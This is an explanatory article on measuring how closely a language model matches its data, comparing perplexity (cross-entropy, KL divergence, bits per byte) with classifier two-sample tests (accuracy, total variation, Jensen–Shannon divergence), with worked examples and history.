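# Classifier two-sample tests and perplexity as measures of how closely a language model matches its data

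## What it means for a language model to match its data

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a large body of writing, aiming to make the probabilities it gives to texts match how often those texts occur. Researchers have two main ways of measuring how close a model comes to this aim. Perplexity is calculated from the probability the model gives to real text that was not used in its training. In a classifier two-sample test, a second program, the classifier, learns from labelled examples to tell the model's text from real text. The better the classifier does on new examples, the worse the match. Both methods compare two probability distributions, so interpreting the results requires knowing what those distributions are and what it could mean for them to be close.

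### From tokens to the probability of a document

Language models work with tokens, short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a common word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a longer word, such as "un", "der" or "stand" (*Context Collapse*, 2026). *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) describes the usual way of building the vocabulary. A program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of entries that most often appear side by side in the data into a new entry, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Because the single characters stay in the vocabulary, the program can split any text into tokens, including words coined after the vocabulary was built.

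Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. The numbers add up to 1. One entry is a special end symbol, which marks the point where a document stops. The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole document x with tokens x₁ to xₙ. One multiplies the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, and so on up to the end symbol:

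Q(x) = q(x₁) · q(x₂ | x₁) · … · q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) · q(end | x₁ … xₙ)

In *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) use a toy model to calculate the probability of the text "The best". The model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 at the start, "best" 0.13 after "The", and the end symbol 0.22 after both, so the whole text gets 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Real documents run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and their probabilities soon become too small for a computer to store as ordinary numbers. Practitioners therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*.

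Without the end symbol, Jurafsky and Martin point out, the probabilities would add up to 1 separately for the texts of each length, so the model would define a different distribution for every length. Even with it, the probabilities of all finite texts can add up to less than 1. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) give an example with only two tokens, a and b. The model can never stop once it has produced a b. Before that, at each step, it continues with a with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.1. The finite texts then have a total probability of 0.1 / (1 − 0.7) = 1/3, and the other 2/3 goes to strings that never end. The paper also proves that this cannot happen with a transformer, the neural-network design behind current large language models. A transformer model therefore defines a proper probability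 distribution over documents, the model distribution Q.

Several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "under" might be one token or two. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes how a model may spread probability over several of these sequences, although standard tokenization produces only one. The exact probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its token sequences. Evaluators usually compute the probability of the standard sequence alone, which may be lower than the total but never higher.

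### The data distribution and held-out text

Q is compared with the data distribution, P. The usual assumption, which Cotterell and colleagues state explicitly, is that the documents in a corpus are independent draws from this single unknown distribution. This is an idealisation. For example, developers often cut long documents into chunks and treat each chunk as a separate draw, which breaks the independence. P also depends on the choice of corpus, so a model's match to its data is always a match to a particular body of text. Jurafsky and Martin trained simple models that count short word sequences on Shakespeare's works and on the *Wall Street Journal*. The sentences the two models generated had almost nothing in common, though both corpora are English.

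P can be studied only through samples. Counting how often phrases occur in a sample gives poor estimates of their probabilities, even for phrases of four words. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and use a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, yet "It cannot be" has only six different continuations in them. Counting is no use for whole documents, since nearly every document occurs once.

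Evaluators set some real documents aside before training and judge the model on this held-out text, because a model can give its training text high probability and still be useless. The distribution that gives a training corpus the highest possible probability puts all of its weight on the documents in that corpus, so it gives any new document probability zero. Serrano and colleagues compare the problem to a student who gets the exam paper a few weeks early, so that the instructor learns nothing from the student's high mark. Jurafsky and Martin warn that someone who tests on the same held-out text many times, keeping whichever changes help, ends up tuning the model to that text. They recommend a separate development set for everyday use and a test set used only once, or very few times, at the end.

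### Drawing text from a model

Plain sampling, or ancestral sampling, produces text one token at a time. A program picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, uses the model to compute new probabilities, and repeats until it picks the end symbol. Jurafsky and Martin picture the vocabulary laid out along the line from 0 to 1, with each word covering a stretch as long as its probability, so that a random number between 0 and 1 always lands on some word. By the chain rule, a document produced this way is an exact draw from Q. Other sampling rules, such as temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling, alter the probabilities before each draw, so their text comes from a different distribution.

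Sampling also differs from training, and from computing the probability of a real document, because the model bases each prediction on its own earlier output instead of real text. Cotterell and colleagues note that small errors can then compound until the text degenerates, a problem called exposure bias.

### Four quantities on a language of four strings

Suppose a language has only four strings, with the probabilities P in the table below, and two models are meant to match P.

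| String | P | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog barks | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| the dog sleeps | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| the cat sleeps | 1/8 | 1/4 | 255/1024 |
| the cat purrs | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/1024 |

Model A has learned the four strings but not their frequencies. Model B's probabilities are correct except after "the cat", where it gives "purrs" a probability of 1/256 instead of 1/2. Since "cat" follows "the" with probability 1/4, Model B gives the whole string a probability of 1/4 × 1/256 = 1/1024 by the chain rule.

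Entropy measures how unpredictable the language is in itself:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

where the sum runs over all strings x. Here it comes to ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; many papers use natural logarithms instead, and their unit, the nat, equals about 1.44 bits. Jurafsky and Martin explain entropy as a lower bound on the average length of a message in the best possible code. Someone could send strings of this language as 0, 10, 110 and 111, with the shortest code for the commonest string, and the average message would be exactly 1.75 digits long.

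Cross-entropy is the average length of the message when the code suits Q but the strings come from P:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x)

Model A uses 2 bits for every string, so its cross-entropy is 2 bits. Model B's cross-entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·2.006 + ⅛·10 ≈ 2.50 bits. Half of that comes from "the cat purrs", which takes 10 bits each time it occurs. Cross-entropy is never less than entropy, and the two are equal only when Q and P are the same.

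Cross-entropy is convenient because an evaluator can estimate it without knowing P. The evaluator computes −log₂ Q(x) for each document in a held-out set and averages the results. Because the documents come from P, the average weights them correctly. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy per token. Models are also trained to minimise cross-entropy. Cotterell and colleagues show that the parameters that minimise it on a corpus are exactly those that maximise the probability of the corpus.

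The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess of cross-entropy over entropy:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)) = H(P, Q) − H(P)

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per string that the sender uses because the code was made for the wrong distribution. A better model could remove this part of the cross-entropy. For model A it is 2 − 1.75 = 0.25 bits, or ½·1 + ¼·0 − ⅛·1 − ⅛·1 when computed directly. For model B it is ½·0 + ¼·0 − ⅛·0.994 + ⅛·7 ≈ 0.75 bits. The models differ by half a bit in both cross-entropy and KL divergence, because H(P) is the same for both. Cross-entropy is therefore enough to rank models, but it can't show how far the better one is from a perfect match, since nobody knows the entropy of real text.

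The order of P and Q matters. KL(P||Q) averages over real strings, so it becomes large when the model gives very little probability to a string that occurs, and infinite when the model gives it none. KL(Q||P) averages over the model's own strings. For model B it is 0.24 bits instead of 0.75, because model B hardly ever produces the string whose probability it badly underestimates.

Total variation distance ignores logarithms and adds up plain differences in probability:

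TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For model A this is ½ (¼ + 0 + ⅛ + ⅛) = 0.25, which matches its KL divergence only by coincidence. For model B it is ½ (0 + 0 + 127/1024 + 127/1024) ≈ 0.124. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no strings, and it is the same in both directions. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of strings. The string *the cat purrs* has probability 1/8 in the language and 1/1024 under model B, a difference of 0.124. No yes-or-no question about a single string separates model B from the language better than asking whether it is *the cat purrs*. For model A the best question is whether the string is *the dog barks*, which has probability 1/2 in the language and 1/4 under the model.

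So model A is better by KL divergence, and model B is better by total variation distance. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) attribute such reversals to how the two measures are defined. KL divergence is one-sided and has no upper limit, so a single string to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate it. Total variation distance depends only on how much probability is misplaced, not on which strings are affected. If model B had moved all its probability for "the cat purrs" to "the cat sleeps", its KL divergence would have been infinite, but its total variation distance would have been 1/8.

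Both quantities are zero only when Q equals P, so they agree about a perfect model. They can disagree about imperfect ones, and this affects training as well as scoring. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single bell curve to data in several clusters, which no single bell curve can match. Minimising KL divergence gave a wide curve that covered all the data but put a good deal of probability where there was no data. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, gave a narrow curve that fitted one cluster well and missed the rest.

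### Two ways of judging the match

Both KL(P||Q) and total variation distance depend on P, which is unknown, so we cannot calculate either one directly for a real model. Perplexity and the classifier test use held-out text instead. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to that text and requires no samples from the model. The classifier test compares the text with samples from the model. It does not use the model's probabilities, so it also works when the owner does not release them or nobody can compute them.

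The two measures can disagree because perplexity rises without limit as the model gives real text less probability, whereas a difference helps a classifier only as often as it appears, whether in text the model neglects or text it overproduces. Theis and colleagues give two extreme examples from image models. A lookup table of training images produces convincing samples but scores poorly on new images. A mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise produces mostly noise, but its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats per image below the good model's, while models can differ by thousands of nats. Knowing this helps a reader choose the measure that suits a given question about a model and judge how much text either needs to be reliable.

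## The case for perplexity

Perplexity summarises how well a model predicts held-out text, one token at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate" as the next token. The evaluator does this for every token in the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the cross-entropy per token, which papers also call log-perplexity or simply the loss. Perplexity is its exponential:

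PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens in the held-out text. The exponential turns an average of logarithms back into a number of choices. In an example from The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling*, a model with a cross-entropy of three bits per symbol is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2³ = 8 equally likely options, so its perplexity is 8. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

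### From the score to the KL divergence

Suppose the held-out set contains N documents from the data distribution P, and the average document has L tokens, counting the end symbol. By the definition of cross-entropy, the negative log-probabilities of the documents add up to about N · H(P, Q). The set contains about N · L tokens. Dividing the first by the second, and using the fact that cross-entropy is entropy plus KL divergence, gives

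ln PPL ≈ (H(P) + KL(P||Q)) / L

The approximation becomes exact as the number of documents grows. Only the KL divergence depends on the model. For two models evaluated on the same text with the same tokenization, H(P) and L are the same, so the model with the lower perplexity has the smaller KL divergence. The difference between the two KL divergences is L times the difference in log-perplexity.

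In the language of four strings from the previous section, every string has three words and an end symbol, so L is 4. Model A has a cross-entropy of 2 bits per string, or 0.5 bits per token, and a perplexity of 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. Model B's perplexity is about 1.54. A perfect model's would be 1.35, which is above 1 because the next token can't always be predicted with certainty.

Two real models might have cross-entropies of 3.00 and 2.99 nats per token. Their perplexities, e^3.00 ≈ 20.1 and e^2.99 ≈ 19.9, look almost the same. But over a document of 1,000 tokens, the gap of 0.01 adds up to a difference of 10 nats in KL divergence from the data. The better model gives a typical document about e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as much probability as the other.

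### Reasons for using it

The strongest reason to trust perplexity is that no model can beat the true probabilities on average, and only a perfect match can equal them, because only then is the KL divergence zero. Suppose "purrs" follows "the cat" half of the time and "sleeps" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/2 has an average loss of 0.69 nats, while one that gives "purrs" 0.9 and "sleeps" 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. Checking how often each model's most likely word is correct would not distinguish them, since both would be right half of the time. The guarantee holds only in expectation, so the worse model can get a lower loss on a limited sample, and researchers have proved that perplexity can misrank models.

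Cross-entropy is also the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a compressor, using the same line from 0 to 1 that is used for sampling. The first token of a document picks out a stretch of the line as long as its probability. The second token picks out a part of that stretch in proportion to its probability, and so on, until the whole document corresponds to a stretch of length Q(x). Some binary fraction with fewer than −log₂ Q(x) + 2 digits always lies inside that stretch and identifies the document. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text exactly. The Gradient calculates that at 1.2 bits per character, 1,000 characters take up 150 bytes instead of about 1,000. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes training a language model as training a compressor or, equivalently,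 a predictor. The link to compression also makes a claimed score checkable, because one can test whether the compressed file decodes to the original text.

Perplexity provides a lot of evidence per document. A thousand held-out documents of a thousand tokens each yield a million scored predictions, whereas a test that gives one result per document yields a thousand. The million predictions provide less evidence than a million independent observations would, since tokens in the same document depend on each other. But two models can predict the same tokens, so passages that are hard for both largely cancel out of the comparison.

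The remaining reasons are practical. An evaluator needs only the model's probabilities and the text, with no classifier to choose, train and tune, and two evaluators who follow the same procedure get the same number. (Generative perplexity, which uses a second model to score a generator's output, is a different quantity.) Developers also minimise the same loss in training, so tracking it on held-out text takes almost no extra computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But training on a loss does not make it the right measure for evaluation, because if KL divergence gives the most weight to the wrong errors, training and evaluation share the mistake.

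### Origins in speech recognition

Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity in 1977 in *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*. Vocabulary size was a poor guide to that difficulty. Ueberla (1994) points out in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* that a 500-word task in which any word can come at any time may be harder than a 700-word task with strong restrictions on which words can follow which. Perplexity measures how many choices remain under such restrictions. By 1994, Ueberla was already describing it as the standard measure for evaluating language models.

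The recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which estimated how well each word fitted the sound, with a language model, which estimated how likely each word was to come next. In Ueberla's example, "peach" and "teach" are hard to tell apart by sound, but the preceding words "He ate the" make "peach" far more likely. Early work found that lower perplexity did not reliably bring fewer recognition errors, and this example suggests why. A language model that moves probability from "teach" to "peach" resolves a confusion that the sound leaves open. Moving the same amount from "bread" to "peach" lowers perplexity by exactly as much when the speaker says "peach", even though the sound had already ruled out "bread". Perplexity reflects how many choices remain and how likely each is, but not which confusions matter to the task. Jurafsky and Martin still advise researchers to confirm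 an improvement in perplexity by testing the model on a real task.

### Tokenizers and context

Log-perplexity depends on L, the number of tokens per document, which depends on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits text into smaller pieces makes each piece easier to predict, which lowers perplexity without improving the model. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens and averages a loss of 2.6 nats per token, while another splits the same text into 200 tokens and averages 3.0 nats. The first model has the lower perplexity, 13.5 against 20.1. But its total loss is 650 nats against 600, so the second model gives the text more probability.

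The remedy is to divide the total loss by a length that no tokenizer can change. Bits per byte is the usual choice:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

In the example, the first model scores 0.94 bits per byte and the second 0.87, which is the correct order. Older work used bits per character in the same way. The Gradient cites a conversion for text with 5.6 characters per word, where a model at 1.2 bits per character has a perplexity of 2.3 per character, or about 105 per word for the same predictions. Bits per byte answers most of the objection, except for the small understatement that comes from scoring only the standard token sequence.

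Comparisons within one company can run into the same difficulty. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on held-out code from its own codebase. The values fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) calculate that the decline has been about seven times faster since early 2026 than it was from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) is concerned that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A correction could move the earliest points relative to the rest, but it could hardly explain an acceleration that began two years after the tokenizer changed.

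Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows this for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. When a test set of Wikipedia articles is cut into separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, the model has to predict the start of each piece with almost no context, and its perplexity is 19.44. When the pieces overlap by half, so that nearly every token has at least 512 others before it, the perplexity is 16.44. This difference of about 0.17 nats per token is much larger than many of the differences between models that researchers want to detect, so a perplexity means little unless the context length is reported with it.

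### Test text in the training data

Perplexity on a test set is a fair score only if the test text was not in the training data. Large training corpora come mostly from the web, where copies of popular test sets also appear. If a model with a loss of 3.00 nats per token memorises 5% of the test text and predicts those tokens almost perfectly, its average loss falls to about 2.85 and its perplexity from 20.1 to about 17.3, although it matches the data distribution no better than before.

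The main defences against leakage are to test on text that is too new or too private to be in the training data. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested 19 models on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all dated after the models' training data ends. OpenAI used its own code, which other developers cannot have trained on.

Each defence has a drawback. Subjects and styles change, so new text comes from a slightly different distribution, and part of the measured loss reflects that shift. Private text prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. It may also be scarce, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. A corpus of code measures how well a model matches code. Critics of OpenAI's chart argued that its recent models had trained on more code, which would make them look better on this measure. Ivanov's results partly address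 this objection, since perplexities on the three kinds of text correlated strongly across models.

### Tokens that depend on distant context

Most tokens in a long document are predictable from the few sentences before them. A small number depend on something much earlier, such as the name of a character who last appeared fifty pages ago. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2025), Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity hides how well a model handles these few because it averages over all tokens.

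A model's failure to use distant context may barely change its perplexity. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on distant context. One model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, and another, which fails to use the earlier passage, gives it 1/1000. The second model loses an extra 6.2 nats on that token, which adds only 0.006 to the average loss and raises a perplexity of 20.0 to 20.1. A tiny improvement on common words would more than offset this, and the second model would rank first.

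Fang and colleagues propose averaging over only the important tokens, which they identify as those that become much easier to predict when the model sees a long context instead of a short one. This score is more informative about long documents, but it no longer estimates KL(P||Q). The ordinary average correctly measures overall fit because it counts each kind of token as often as it occurs, but it is a poor guide to how well the model predicts rare kinds.

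### The unknown entropy of text

Even with the tokenizer, context and test text controlled, log-perplexity still includes the unknown entropy H(P). A model at 3.00 nats per token might be 0.1 or 1.0 nats above the best possible score. A classifier test avoids this problem in principle, because no classifier can do better than chance when Q equals P.

Researchers have tried to estimate the entropy of text, which sets the lowest perplexity a model can reach, by measuring how well people predict text. Claude Shannon published the first serious attempt in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He took 100 passages of 100 characters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and had a person guess each next letter until the guess was right. The numbers of guesses carry the same information as the text, because an identical twin who guessed in the same order could reconstruct the text from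 them. From the frequencies of these numbers, Shannon calculated that the entropy was between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for an alphabet of 26 letters and a space.

Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guessing with gambling in 1978. Their subjects divided their capital among the 27 possible next symbols and received 27 times whatever they had staked on the correct one. If Sₙ is the capital after n symbols, starting from 1, then the estimate of entropy is

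log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

in bits per character. A subject who spreads the money evenly never gains anything, so the estimate stays at log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. Better predictions make the capital grow and bring the estimate down. Cover and King obtained about 1.3 bits. A bet on each symbol is in effect a probability, so the gambler plays the part of a language model and the estimate is the gambler's cross-entropy. On average it can't fall below the true entropy, but it can lie well above it.

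Compression programs give more upper limits of this kind. The Gradient reports that Teahan and Cleary reached 1.461 bits per character in 1996 on the last chapter of the same Jefferson biography. In 2019 the neural network Transformer-XL reached 0.99 on a sample of English Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure shows that 1.3 bits is not a floor for written English in general, which has no single entropy because each corpus has its own. It doesn't refute Shannon or Cover and King, since the sample is a different text with a larger set of characters. A better predictor can lower an upper limit, but a lower limit is much harder to get, and Shannon's rests on the assumption that the person guessed in the ideal order. For the corpora on which developers train current models, nobody has a lower limit close enough to the models' scores to be useful.

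### Fit to data and capability

In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI capability. Pachocki called for common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they understood their models' behaviour better. A week later chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they described perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check compliance. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, loss comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses what a model gains afterwards from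 reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems. Second, a lab could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

Kaplan's figures clearly separate fit from capability by comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. A minimum allowed loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

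Ivanov estimated the size of the effect for models with public weights, using a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and its tokenizer-adjusted log-perplexity before reinforcement learning. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved over the same period. Ivanov notes that it is uncertain whether this carries over to the leading labs' models, especially if a limit made other routes to capability more attractive.

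None of this counts against perplexity as a measure of how closely a model matches its data. Reinforcement learning changes what a model can do without aiming at a closer match, and a model can be capable while matching badly. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it may still be as capable as any other model. A classifier with enough text would also distinguish that model's output from real text by the missing letter.

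## The case for classifier two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test doesn't require knowing the data's entropy, because the score for a perfect match is known in advance. If the model matches its data perfectly, no classifier can label more than half of the documents correctly in the long run.

### Running the test

The evaluator first collects equal numbers of real and generated documents. The real ones should be held-out text, because otherwise a model that only repeated its training documents might pass. The generated ones should come from plain sampling if the evaluator wants to judge the model itself.

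Next, the evaluator removes differences between the two sets that have nothing to do with the model. Real documents often carry traces of the software that collected them, such as odd line breaks or a particular style of quotation mark, and generated ones may all stop at the same maximum length. A classifier would quickly find these clues, so the evaluator converts both sets to the same plain format and cuts the documents to matching lengths. But if a model really does write documents that are too short, matching the lengths hides that fault.

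The evaluator then labels the documents, shuffles them and splits them into a training part and a test part. Chunks from one long document should all go into the same part. Otherwise the classifier could learn a character's name from one chunk of a novel, use it to recognise another chunk, and beat chance even if the language model were perfect.

The classifier can be any program that takes a document and estimates the probability that it is real, from a simple formula based on word counts to a large neural network. The evaluator can try as many designs as time allows on the training part, but should use the test part only once, at the end. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test documents for which its estimate falls on the correct side of 1/2.

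### Comparing the accuracy with chance

If P and Q are equal, the classifier labels each test document correctly with probability 1/2. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) explain in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* that the accuracy over n test documents then approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

Suppose a classifier labels 560 of 1,000 test documents correctly. Its accuracy is 0.06 above chance, and the standard deviation under chance is 1/(2√1000) ≈ 0.0158, so z = 0.06/0.0158 ≈ 3.8. If P and Q were equal, a result this high would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. At a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would reject equality at about 526 correct labels.

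A test can also miss a real difference. Suppose the classifier would be right with probability 1/2 + ε on an endless supply of new documents, and the evaluator accepts a false-alarm risk of α. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the power of the test, the probability that it detects the difference, is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z_α/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and z_α is the value it exceeds with probability α, so z_α is 1.645 when α is 5%. The numerator measures how far the expected accuracy is above the threshold for rejection, and the denominator is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer. With a true accuracy of 56%, the power is about 98% for 1,000 test documents but only 33% for 100. Detecting smaller differences requires far more documents.

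The formula also shows a trade-off in choosing a classifier. A more flexible one can find subtler differences, which raises ε, but it needs more training documents, leaving fewer for the test.

Training a classifier to test whether two samples differ isn't inherently wasteful. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) shows that, for two bell-shaped distributions that differ only in their means, the classifier's power grows with the amount of data at the best possible rate, though it may be worse than that of the best direct test by a small constant factor. *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (2023) proves near-optimal results of this kind for several other classes of distributions. These results don't directly cover text, which belongs to none of these simple classes.

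### Shuffled labels and ranked scores

The formula for chance results holds only if the evaluator trains and tests the classifier on separate documents. An evaluator with few documents may want to use all of them for both, but a flexible classifier can then memorise the labels, so it will score well above 50% even if P and Q are equal.

*On Multivariate Goodness–of–Fit and Two–Sample Testing* (Friedman, 2003) gives a permutation version of the test for this situation. The evaluator computes the score with the true labels, then shuffles the labels at random among the documents, trains a new classifier on them and computes its score. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how high the score can get through memorisation alone. If only 3 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the true one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 4 in 1,000. The drawback is that the evaluator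 must train a thousand classifiers, which is quick for a word-count formula but not for a large neural network.

Accuracy also discards information, because it depends only on whether each number falls above or below 1/2. Suppose a classifier gives every real document 0.4 and every generated one 0.3. It labels everything as generated, so its accuracy is 50%, yet its numbers separate the two kinds perfectly. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, measures this separation. The ROC curve plots the share of real documents that the classifier labels as real against the share of generated documents that it labels as real, at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real document gets a higher number than a randomly chosen generated one. It is 0.5 for a classifier that cannot separate the two kinds and 1 for the classifier in the example.

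### What the best possible classifier measures

Imagine a classifier that can calculate P and Q exactly. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who used a classifier to train an image generator, derived its output. The usual way to score a classifier that outputs probabilities is log loss, the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a document x, minimising log loss means choosing the output y that maximises P(x) ln y + Q(x) ln(1 − y). Setting the derivative P(x)/y − Q(x)/(1 − y) to zero gives

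y = P(x) / (P(x) + Q(x))

This is also the true probability that x is real when half of all documents are real. The table gives these outputs for the language of four strings and the two imperfect models from the first section.

| String | P | Output against model A | Output against model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the dog barks | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| the dog sleeps | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the cat sleeps | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
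| the cat purrs | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.99 |

The accuracy of this classifier depends only on the total variation distance. Let S be the set of documents that a classifier labels as real. It is right about a share P(S) of the real documents and 1 − Q(S) of the generated ones, so its accuracy is

½ P(S) + ½ (1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½ (P(S) − Q(S))

The best choice of S contains every document that is more probable under P than under Q. P(S) − Q(S) is then as large as possible, so by definition it equals the total variation distance (TV). The best accuracy is therefore 1/2 + TV/2, which is 62.5% against model A (TV = 0.25) and about 56.2% against model B (TV = 0.124).

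Its log loss measures something else. Goodfellow and colleagues' result implies that the lowest possible log loss is ln 2 − JSD(P, Q), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M), with M = ½ (P + Q)

A classifier that always outputs 1/2 has a log loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and the divergence is how much the best possible classifier, which knows P and Q, lowers that loss. It runs from 0, when the distributions are equal, to ln 2, when they share no documents. Unlike the KL divergence, it can't be infinite, because M gives every document at least half the probability that P does.

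A classifier's log loss and accuracy can rank models differently. In the example, model A is closer to the data by log loss, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.042 nats against 0.051 for model B, but model B is closer by accuracy. Model B almost never produces "the cat purrs", so the classifier is nearly certain that this sentence came from the data. Log loss improves more when a correct answer is more certain, whereas accuracy counts every correct answer the same.

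Nobody can calculate P for real text, so evaluators can't build the best possible classifier. But a trained classifier can't beat the best one, so its accuracy sets a lower limit on the total variation distance. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, the distance is at least 2a − 1. The result of 560 out of 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.12 for this limit. After allowing for chance in the test set, the distance is at least 0.07 with 95% confidence, and it may be much larger. Cross-entropy instead gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, because it includes the entropy of the text.

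### Early history

Friedman, a Stanford statistician, presented the method at a physics conference in 2003. Classical tests compare single measurements, such as heights, and quickly lose power when each observation consists of many measurements. Friedman used a classifier to reduce each observation to one number, then applied a classical test to those numbers. He also warned that, with enough data, such tests nearly always reject equality because two distributions are seldom exactly the same.

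*Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language* (Smith, 2012) applied the idea to evaluating language models. Smith objected to perplexity because only probabilistic models have one, two models must share a vocabulary to be compared, and a single event with probability zero makes the score infinite. Bits per byte has since removed much of the vocabulary problem. Smith proposed a contest between two players instead. One, called Zellig after the linguist Zellig Harris, alters a real sentence or writes a substitute for it. The other, called Claude after Claude Shannon and unrelated to Anthropic's later models, sees both versions in random order and has to pick the fake. Smith noted that the result depends on both players. If Zellig copies the real sentence, no Claude can do better than 50%, and if Zellig strings letters together at random, any Claude will do well.

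Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, used classifiers to compare two models because they couldn't compute the likelihoods they needed. They wanted to know whether a variational autoencoder, which writes each sentence from a hidden vector of numbers, was better than an ordinary language model at filling in the last fifth of a sentence. They trained the classifiers on 320,000 sentences, half of them with endings written by a model. A classifier that used only word counts could tell real endings from the ordinary model's 78% of the time and from the autoencoder's 72% of the time. For a neural network that read the words in order, the figures were 89% and 86%. The autoencoder did better on both tests, since its endings were harder to detect. A separate language model that scored the completed sentences, much as generative perplexity does, rated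 the two about equally. The ordinary model had filled in stock endings such as "he said", which are individually probable but were easy to notice when repeated.

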